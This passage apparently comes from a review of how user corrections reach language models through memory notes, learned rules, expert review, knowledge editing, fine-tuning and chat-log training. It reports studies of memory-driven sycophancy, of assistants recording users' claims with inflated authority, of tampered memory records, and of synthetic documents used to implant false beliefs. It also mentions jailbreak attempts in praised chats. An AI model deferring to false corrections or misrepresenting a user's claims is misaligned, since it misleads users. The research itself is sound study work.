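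Hazoom and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They had no reference answers, so they used a model to judge whether each new answer reflected the user's correction. The share that did rose from 52.2% to 73.4%, but an answer that repeated a mistaken correction would have counted as a success. In a five-day live test, hiding the notes from some users reduced their thumbs-up ratings, which measure approval, by about 11%, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

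### Turning corrections into rules

A note about one case helps only with questions about that case. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns groups of corrections into rules. The system answers questions about a table of 159 records from trials of immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. Many questions ask for something the table implies but doesn't list, such as which platinum drug a treatment included.

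A remembered answer such as "this trial used carboplatin" applies to only one trial, but a rule that picks out the platinum drug named in the treatment column works for every trial, including ones added later. To create such rules, the system groups corrected values by question type and the column they depend on, and a language model writes a short program that reproduces them. If there are at least six different values, the system withholds 30% of them and accepts the program only if it gets at least 90% right both on the withheld values and on those used to write it.

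The researchers supplied corrections on 299 questions, and the system used them to produce 24 programs. On 1,201 held-out questions, the share of correct values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. Both sets of questions covered the same trials, so some of that gain could have come from remembered answers. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, the share of correct values rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the programs also worked on trials with no corrections.

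The improvement was uneven. Scores rose from 21.0% to 93.1% on questions about dosing schedules and from 56.0% to 88.8% on questions about platinum drugs, but scores on 20 of the 31 question types changed by less than one point. The held-out questions were of the same 31 types as the corrected ones, so the experiment did not test whether the rules help with new types.

A system can also apply a rule to questions it doesn't fit, which does more harm than an irrelevant note. On 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels, the score fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system applied a rule it had learned for a related type of question. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each learned rule.

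No clinician used the system in this study. The researchers simulated corrections with reference answers, so every correction was true. The acceptance test would not reliably catch false ones, because it compares a program with other corrections and not with an independent source. If a user consistently put a drug in the wrong class, a program that did the same would pass and spread the mistake to every trial of that drug.

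### When the stored note is false

A search program ranks notes by how well they match the question, so it retrieves a false note as readily as a true one. Madaan and colleagues assumed that nobody would give false feedback on purpose, but acknowledged that this assumption was unlikely to hold in practice.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured the effect on questions with known or widely agreed answers. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, passed the conversations to three commercial memory systems, and asked a model the related question in a new chat. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 chose the user's wrong answer on questions it otherwise got right.

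| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The harm was small on factual questions, though the notes at least doubled it. It was severe on moral dilemmas, for which the researchers had chosen cases with broad agreement about the right answer. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

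True notes helped by the same mechanism. When the user had been right and the assistant supportive, notes corrected 38 to 43% of models' wrong answers to science questions. Under the same conditions, false notes overturned 4 to 9% of right answers. As with challenges inside a conversation, an accurate model has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. For a model that starts with 88 of 100 answers right, the Mem0 rates mean that true notes on every question would add about 4.5 right answers and false notes would remove about 3.6, so the benefit of the memory depends largely on how often its users are right.

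The notes did more harm than the full conversations because the memory systems left out parts of the exchange. Mem0 stored mainly what the user had said and dropped the assistant's objections. The rate for later moral judgements was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake in the original chat. Bensal and colleagues then replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of about the same length that covered both speakers. This reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8% on moral questions and from 4.3% to 1.3% on science questions, without worsening the model's recall of facts from past chats.

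Some assistants decide what to save in their notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models in two such systems. A user made a dubious claim in one chat, and the assistant then answered three neutral questions in a second chat, with only its notes to draw on. The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. Assistants could be more likely to save claims they find convincing, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task. Most of the claims concerned social judgements or preferences, so these figures measure reliance on the user's view, not factual accuracy.

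Newer models did better. With one of the two systems, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The most recent models from four companies objected to more claims and saved fewer, but they still relied on a claim in 40.8% of runs where they had saved it, compared with 16.8% of runs where they had not.

In 38.8% of runs, the assistant also recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact about the user. In 25% of runs, the note left out that the claim came from the user. A correction meant for one occasion can likewise become a general instruction when it is saved. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that picks up corrections from ordinary conversation and tries to judge which are meant to last.

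False notes are also hard for the model to detect. In an experiment reported in *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers altered records in an assistant's memory. This raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered records. When the researchers asked the model to find the fault, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. Even when told that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to how it had answered, because the record appeared to support the answer.

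Errors can multiply if an assistant saves its own work as a guide for later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added errors to a driving agent's initial memory, and the agent's performance dropped quickly within 500 runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a possible but not inevitable loop in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's later work, and the agent derives the same rule again from that work.

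Deleting a false note sometimes solves the problem. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent's notes included the false belief that it had to build towers by throwing blocks because placing them was unreliable. Its tower-building score rose significantly after the researchers erased this belief. Deletion helps less when the task requires the information the note should have contained. In *StateWise* (2026), agents scored 80.7% on the main outcome measure with a correct record and 45.3% with the record removed, only modestly better than with a corrupted one.

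Telling the assistant that a claim was wrong is less effective than asking it to change the note. Mao and colleagues tested both remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. In one of the two systems, the failure rate fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took back the claim in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the assistant to correct or delete the note. Even after two such requests, about three quarters of the saved claims remained. An instruction to treat every note as unverified lowered the failure rate most, to 27.8%. Bensal and colleagues also found that a similar warning reduced sycophancy, but it slightly lowered the model's accuracy in recalling past conversations.

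### Expert review before a note is shared

A false note in a company's shared database can affect every customer. In the system Hazoom and colleagues describe, a note is normally published only after an administrator or the owner of that area of knowledge approves it, but companies can switch this review off.

The most detailed record of expert review comes from an Indian eye hospital. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment…*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) followed a chatbot for cataract patients for 24 weeks, during which 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages. Doctors and hospital coordinators checked the answers and corrected the faulty ones, and a senior surgeon then decided which corrected answers should enter the shared database. According to *CataractBot* (2024), an earlier paper on the design, the surgeon received a spreadsheet every evening, and the model was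 instructed to give the approved answers priority over the rest of the database.

The surgeon approved 205 of the 290 answers reviewed, after editing about half of those 205. Most edits added information, and some replaced a date or a staff member's name with wording that would suit any patient. The share of chatbot answers that the staff judged accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. The study had no comparison group, and the staff who rated the answers had also written the corrections, so the rise may partly reflect answers that better matched their preferences.

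The doctors sometimes disagreed. One approved the answer that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed this to two weeks. The surgeon added the second version without removing the first. The chatbot then gave patients "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and individual doctors kept correcting it. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest keeping a separate section of the database for each doctor.

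Review also takes time that experts may not have. Hospital staff left about a quarter of the questions about schedules and other practical matters unchecked. A missing review doesn't show whether an answer was right. The support assistant for supercomputing centre users in *AskALCF* (2026) records an unreviewed diagnosis as uncertain, never as approved. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) tries to apply each correction more widely. When an expert corrects one entry in a technical dictionary, the system proposes matching changes to related entries, which the expert can approve or reject.

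Neither the hospital study's researchers nor Hazoom and colleagues planted false corrections to see how many the reviewers would catch. The surgeon judged corrections written by doctors and trained coordinators, while a public chatbot's reviewer would have to judge corrections from anyone.

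## Corrections written into the model's weights

A stored note affects an answer only if the search finds it, whereas a change to the model's weights needs no search. Developers can make such a change by knowledge editing or by fine-tuning the model on text that contains the corrected fact. Either method can make the model repeat the fact, but getting it to apply the fact to other questions has required far more training text or a model that reasons before it answers.

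### How an edit works

Editing methods treat a fact as a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an object *o*, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "Paris Saint-Germain". An edit replaces the object with a new one, *o*′, here "Inter Miami". If *f*(*q*) is the original model's answer to a question *q*, and *f*′(*q*) is the edited model's answer, the goal is:

*f*′(*q*) = *o*′ if *q* asks for the *r* of *s*, and *f*′(*q*) = *f*(*q*) otherwise.

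Two of the three standard scores measure the first half of this formula, reliability on the edited question and generality on paraphrases of it. The third, locality, measures the second half on unrelated questions. *SCAN* (2026), which presents a newer editing method, counts an edit as reliable if *o*′ is the model's most probable answer.

ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods, rely on research into where models produce facts. A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers for every word. The middle layers seem to look up what the model has learned about a subject when they process the subject's name. To teach the model that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, the editing program searches for a list of numbers that would make the model give that answer, then changes the weights in these layers so that his name produces that list. MEND trains a second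 network to compute the weight changes. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store the new fact in an added component.

### Consequences of an edited fact

Taken literally, the formula is too narrow. When Messi changed clubs, his league and country of residence changed too, but the formula would leave those answers unchanged. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023) called these further changes ripple effects and tested them with a benchmark, RippleEdits, which has an average of about 19 to 27 questions per edit. The researchers counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, edited models averaged only 38 to 66% accuracy.

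These models were small by today's standards, and the oldest was GPT-2. After ROME edits, GPT-2 got 37.9% of questions right when they combined the new fact with a fact about the new object, such as the country of Messi's new club. When the question only used another name for the subject, every model scored at least 86.8% with every method.

The edits also damaged other facts about the same subject. After an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should still name the same mother. GPT-2 got 37.6% of such questions right after ROME edits, although it had answered all of them correctly before. In a sample of ROME's failures on Meta's first LLaMA model, about a fifth of the answers were the same as before the edit. The rest were evasions, such as "unknown", or new errors.

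Cohen and colleagues got their best results by putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. With this method, LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than it did after ROME edits. In these models, a correction made in conversation carried over to the facts that follow from it better than the same correction written into the weights.

One reason is that some edits attach the new answer to the subject instead of to the question. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested three models after MEMIT edits. The models still favoured the new answer in 70 to 75% of cases when asked something else about the edited subject, but in only 18 to 21% when asked about the edited relation for a different subject. A model edited to say that Messi plays for Inter Miami might also give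 "Inter Miami" as his birthplace.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a cruder shortcut. The edited model tended to answer "Y" whether the edit was "X is Y" or "X is not Y", and whether the test sentence began "X is" or "X is not". If a user rejected "Sydney" without giving the right answer, and developers turned that into the edit "The capital of Australia is not Sydney", the model might become more likely to answer "Sydney".

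Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each invented fact, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

| Order in the training sentences | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
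| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the model had seen only the name-first order and was given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise as her son. Across 1,573 pairs of celebrities and parents that it had supplied itself, it could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time. Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores.

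### Why earlier success rates were too high

Earlier papers on editing methods often reported that about 96% of edits succeeded on the edited question. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on factual questions that the models had got wrong, and let the edited models answer freely. On Llama 2, the methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average. The new questions were somewhat harder, but that explains little of the difference, since success rates also fell to 44% and 56% on the two benchmarks from earlier papers.

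Most of the drop came from two features of the old scoring. One was teacher forcing, in which the test program supplies the correct earlier words before the model predicts each next word. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have begun with "Albert" is still given "Wilhelm" and can earn credit for the other two words. The program also cut off each answer at the length of the right one. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, an edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", and then added that it ended at noon on April 2nd. The old scoring would have removed the second part.

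When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 decide where to end its answers and changed nothing else, ROME's success rate fell from 78.3% to 55.6% and WISE's from 48.2% to 10.8%. The table gives their results for Llama 3 on the new questions. The first three columns of figures are for single edits, and the last two are for 1,000 edits made one after another to the same model.

| Method | Old scoring | Free answers | Free answers to paraphrases | Free answers after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
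|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME, refined version | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 13.8% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 10.3% | 2.2% | 100.0% |

With the three best methods, single edits did not do much worse on paraphrases than on the original wording. The main weakness was that a large share of edits failed to produce a clean answer to any version of the question.

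### Thousands of successive edits

A company acting on its users' corrections would need to make many edits, and the last two columns show why that is difficult. After 1,000 edits, fine-tuning kept some of the new facts but destroyed almost all the unrelated answers, while GRACE preserved the unrelated answers but taught the model almost nothing. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches. Each new batch undid some of the earlier edits, and fewer edits in the later batches worked initially.

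Thede, Roth and colleagues ran a much longer test in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025). They compared versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They used these to update five models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, in eight large batches. On Llama 2, ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits the model was no more accurate on the new facts than before editing.

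Two ordinary techniques did better. One stored the questions and answers as notes and retrieved the two closest matches for each prompt. It scored nearly perfectly on the stored questions and 78.6% on rephrased ones, but answering took up to twice as long. The other was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It worked well for about 100,000 edits, after which accuracy fell back towards its starting level or below it. Blending each batch's new weights with the earlier ones prevented most of this forgetting but slowed learning at first.

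None of this helped much with questions that needed two updated facts. For example, a model might have to name the company that makes the product podcasts are named after. That requires two facts from Wikidata, that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The second fact is hard to find because the question doesn't mention the iPod. The search retrieved both facts for only about 10% of these questions, and even when it did, the models had trouble combining them.

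Later work suggests that these limits come from particular methods. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that earlier comparisons implemented fine-tuning badly. Its corrected version, which trains only selected parts of the model, outperformed the leading editing methods, handled 100,000 edits, and worked on models with up to 72 billion weights. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes new facts into a separate memory component inside the model, and reports that they remained accessible after 5,000 successive edits, with little effect on unrelated answers.

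### Models that work out the consequences themselves

Ye and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an edit alone does not determine how the model's other answers will change. The edit specifies the answer to one question, but infinitely many settings of the weights would produce that answer, and they can differ on other questions. If the edit is "Messi plays for Inter Miami", some settings would also make the model say that he lives in the United States, while others would have it say that he still lives in France. Which setting results depends on the model's existing weights and on details of the editing algorithm that researchers do not fully understand.

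A model can avoid this problem by reasoning in steps. It can first recall that Messi plays for Inter Miami, then recall where that club is based, and combine the two. The edit has to supply only the first fact. Traditional tests prevented this by having the model complete a sentence directly, such as one that begins "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is".

Ye and colleagues applied several of the older editing methods to recent chat models and asked complex questions in ordinary conversation, with no special prompting. The models used the edited fact correctly in their reasoning in a high proportion of cases, and more capable models did so more often. *EngramEdit* reports a similar effect on questions that take up to four steps to answer. These findings change how to read the poor results from 2023, because an edit that repairs only one item can still improve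 answers to other questions if the model looks up that item while it reasons.

This works only if the reasoning calls up the edited fact in a form that the edit covers, and an edit that attaches "Inter Miami" to every question about Messi could spoil the intermediate steps too. *CRANE* (2026) examines reasoning models that handle images as well as text. Methods that changed the weights enough to generalise, such as fine-tuning, also destroyed the models' step-by-step format, while methods that left the weights largely alone did not generalise. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still finds very low scores on facts that follow from an edited one, although its tests include models as old as GPT-2.

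### What new facts do to other answers

Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on questions that have nothing to do with the new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this with Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt and grouped the questions by how often it was right. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group and tested every copy on held-out questions. They reported results both for training that stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and for training that continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised all the training data.

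| Facts used in training | Held-out accuracy, stopped early | Held-out accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy after 50 passes on held-out questions the model had always got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice was always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| First choice was sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in some random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

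After memorising facts it had never produced, the model failed on 44% of held-out questions it had previously always got right. Gekhman and colleagues link this to hallucination, the invention of false answers, because the training rewards the model for stating things its existing knowledge doesn't support. The decline was close to linear. When the training mixed known and unknown facts, memorising known ones raised accuracy on held-out questions and memorising unknown ones lowered it by about as much.

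Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but largely because the model had not yet learned most of the facts that were new to it. Removing those facts from the training data gave nearly the same accuracy. Neither remedy is much help to a developer who wants to teach the model the corrected facts.

The second row of the table is more encouraging, and it comes closer than any editing test to showing that corrections can help with questions nobody corrected. Training on facts the model sometimes got right improved its answers to other questions the most, especially questions it also got right only some of the time. "Canberra" is probably such a fact for most chatbots, which may say "Sydney" on one occasion and get it right on another. Correcting such an answer may teach the model to make better use of what it has already learned. But the effect was smaller on types of question that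 the training had not covered, and since PaLM 2 had not previously been trained to follow instructions, some of the improvement may have come from practice with the question-and-answer format.

A single new fact can also turn up in answers where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text, about hurricanes, ended with the claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model suggested vermilion as a colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. The researchers call this spill-over priming. They measured it as the average factor by which training raised the probability of a text's key word, such as vermilion, in other contexts. Priming was much weaker for questions on other themes, such as countries or jobs, and when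 the model was given the text in its prompt instead of being trained on it.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the key word in that sentence before training. Priming was likely when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that level. By this measure, correcting an answer that the model nearly got right should be fairly safe, while teaching it something to which it gives a very low probability is risky. Limiting repetition offers little protection, because three presentations of a text, with twenty rounds of other training between them, were enough to produce the pattern.

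Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming without losing the new fact. The first was to rewrite the texts that caused the most priming so that intermediate statements led up to the surprising word. This cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in two open models. The second was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes from training. This cut priming by a median of 96% in PaLM 2 without making the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, though the researchers could not explain why this worked.

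### Training on restatements and consequences

If a model does not infer "B is A" from "A is B" during training, developers can put both statements in the training data. Berglund and colleagues had earlier added paraphrases without success, but their paraphrases always kept the original order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved results on reversed questions.

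Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, had a model write additional training text. The model rephrased and reversed each statement, and wrote out conclusions that followed from combining the training documents. The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original and additional text. On reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning scored close to zero. Putting all the facts in the prompt gave almost perfect scores, and fine-tuning with the additional text did nearly as well.

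To rule out prior knowledge, Lampinen and colleagues also used nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". The additional text again helped with reversals and with conclusions drawn from two statements. It helped much less when the only fact in training about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. The method therefore extends a correction mainly to consequences that another model can write down in advance.

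Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further in *Believe It or Not*. To implant a fact in Llama 3.3 70B, they had a model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the fact was true, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without mixing or a similar measure, the trained model brought up the fact in answers to unrelated questions. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, and writing them cost roughly $80 per fact with one model and $16 with a cheaper one.

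The researchers used false facts so that they could tell them apart from what the model already knew. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven and when it answered questions about bakery safety and the cost of maintaining equipment. AlphaEdit, an editing method related to MEMIT, did poorly on the same tests. To use it, Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into many single-sentence edits, which may explain why they found less generalisation than Ye and colleagues did with simple facts.

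With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on questions about indirect effects. A test that only repeats the corrected question would miss this difference. Invented chats worked as well as documents only when the model trained on the user's messages along with the assistant's. Training on the assistant's replies alone, which is the usual practice, made the new belief weaker.

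Facts that the researchers put in the prompt also influenced related answers, but the model often abandoned them when a second model argued against them for four turns. Facts learned from the varied documents mostly survived both such arguments and an instruction to doubt what the model had learned in recent training. Only claims that clashed with basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were fragile. This persistence is useful if the correction was right, but if it was wrong, the same procedure spreads the error to related questions and makes it harder for later users to argue the model out of it. The model also has little means of discounting a poor source, since it learned the documents' claims equally well whether they were attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all.

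## Training on logs of real conversations

In the editing and fine-tuning experiments, the researchers chose the new fact and knew whether it was true. When a company trains on its users' chats, usually nobody has checked whether a user who wrote "that's wrong" was right. Training on such logs can raise the ratings that people and automatic judges give a model's answers. It has improved accuracy much less, except in one experiment where the simulated users always pointed to a real error.

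### What the logs contain

Meta released some chat logs from its experimental chatbot BlenderBot 3, but companies rarely publish theirs, so most researchers rely on two public collections. WildChat has just over a million conversations, about half of them in English. Its creators gave people free access to the models behind ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024 in return for permission to publish the chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that people had to find the free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, so they were probably more technically minded than most ChatGPT users. An unusually large share of the chats also comes from heavy users. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that the other collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a million conversations with 25 models. Many of its users were testing chatbots against each other on a comparison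 site, and their requests are shorter and odder than those in WildChat.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages into five types. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, 4.8% repeated one without adding anything, and only 1.25% contained praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages repeated a request with feedback, probably because satisfied users have left by then.

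Few of these retries may involve a user pointing out an error. Jin and colleagues give three examples, and none concerns a wrong fact. One user asked for 20 more ideas for a summer camp and wanted them to be creative, another added a new angle to a question about a fictional world, and the third complained that an essay was too short.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of feedback. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, 17% expressed a negative judgement of the previous answer, 1% a positive one, and 82% neither. Leaving first messages out of Jin and colleagues' count as well puts their share of retries with feedback at 36%, about twice the 17% in *WILDREWARD*. The amount of feedback found in a log therefore depends heavily on what researchers count.

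### Finding the feedback

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so Jin and colleagues use GPT-4o. They give it two of a user's requests, and it classifies the second as a new task, a retry with or without feedback, or praise. The prompt leaves out the chatbot's answer, so the label can't depend on whether that answer was right.

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two human labellers agreed on whether a message contained any feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On short excerpts, 81% of the model's labels were correct. In whole conversations, however, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

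Larger models seem to do better. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found few mistakes when they checked 100 of the final labels by hand. But the results were less reassuring when Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, used Qwen3-32B to relabel user reactions from the same collection. Its labels matched 81% of the original labels on whether the user was satisfied, and it labeled about half of the reactions unclear, although Peng and colleagues had already removed the ones they considered neutral.

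All these checks concern whether a message is a complaint. A labelling model can identify every complaint correctly and still pass on all the mistaken ones, because "No, it's Melbourne" is as clear an objection to an answer about Australia's capital as "No, it's Canberra".

Users don't complain about most errors, so most errors can't be labeled from complaints. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found failures in 63% of the conversations, counting answers that missed the user's purpose as well as false ones. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, and only 12% of the failures were plainly visible. In one common pattern, the chatbot confidently stated a wrong answer and the user accepted it.

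This is partly because 63% of the conversations consisted of one request and one answer, so users had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a sign of trouble fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4, which failed much less often. Those tests included no user replies, so they cannot show whether people now report a larger share of errors.

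### The dispute over complaints

Researchers disagree about how much training can gain from the feedback that does exist. The simplest approach is preference training that uses praise and complaints as ratings, but users sometimes praise answers that a model shouldn't give. From each collection, Liu, Zhang and Choi took 1,000 requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read the chats, they found that users tended to praise a model for complying with an improper request. In the LMSYS data, many of the praised answers came from attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The problem was less widespread in WildChat, where the requests that led to praise were on average the best written.

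Liu, Zhang and Choi therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn a complaint. In one version it was given only the request, and in the other it was also given the original answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with the new answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions with one follow-up each, and on WildBench, which has real users' requests that are about five times as long and more complex. GPT-4 graded the answers in both tests. The table gives the results for training on WildChat.

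| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint not shown | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

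Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a better model. Showing the better model the user's complaint raised scores on the short questions in MT-Bench but lowered them on the long ones in WildBench, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. With LMSYS data, the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, but raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

One possible reason is that long requests already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to anticipate complaints may then add things nobody asked for, such as making every pasta recipe vegan. A simpler comparison fits this explanation. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to WildChat requests, and a reward model scored them against the originals. New answers written with the user's complaint as input beat the originals 84% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, but only 46% of the time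 when it was given just the first request.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is useful and the automatic judges are at fault. Besides their experiment with planted errors, they took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the criticised answers with and without the feedback. Another model then judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint.

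| Revising model | Complaint resolved without feedback | Complaint resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% |

When the judge compared the two revisions of each answer directly, it still tended to prefer the one written without feedback. For the larger model, it chose that revision in 55% of cases and the one written with feedback in 33%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that judges of this kind, including the reward model that Liu, Zhang and Choi used, give higher scores for polished writing but not for fixing mistakes.

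They also had Gemini 3 Flash choose between a repaired and an unrepaired answer, both written by the smaller model. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error without feedback, and 72% of the time when it would have needed the feedback. Users' corrections are most valuable for errors that the model can't find, and a judge of similar ability is more likely to fail to recognize when those errors have been fixed.

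The results from real conversations are weaker evidence than those from planted errors. The researchers used only the 47.9% of feedback that passed their relevance check, so the results describe the more useful half of what people write. A human annotator agreed with 86% of the model's decisions about relevance. Human agreement with the judgements of whether a revision had resolved the complaint was much lower than for the planted errors, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81. The measure also favours revisions written with the complaint in view, since it is based on whether they did what the complaint said. If a user had wrongly insisted that the answer was Melbourne, a revision that said "Melbourne" could count as a success.

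A biased judge also doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because Liu, Zhang and Choi used the same judge and grading instructions for both tests, and training on complaints raised scores on one and lowered them on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models. They measured whether a complaint helps a model revise the answer it refers to, and they expect their findings to hold for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi measured how a trained model answers other people's questions. Both could be right, since a complaint may help a model fix one answer but be a poor guide to what the next person wants.

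### Preferring the rewritten answer

Jin and colleagues turned complaints into training data by having a model rewrite the criticised answer. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no reward model. Let *x* be the conversation up to the criticised answer together with a short summary of the user's preferences, *y*⁻ the original answer and *y*⁺ the rewrite. *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. Training changes the weights to maximise

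log *σ*( *β* [ log( *π*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( *π*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ] )

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly training responds to each pair.

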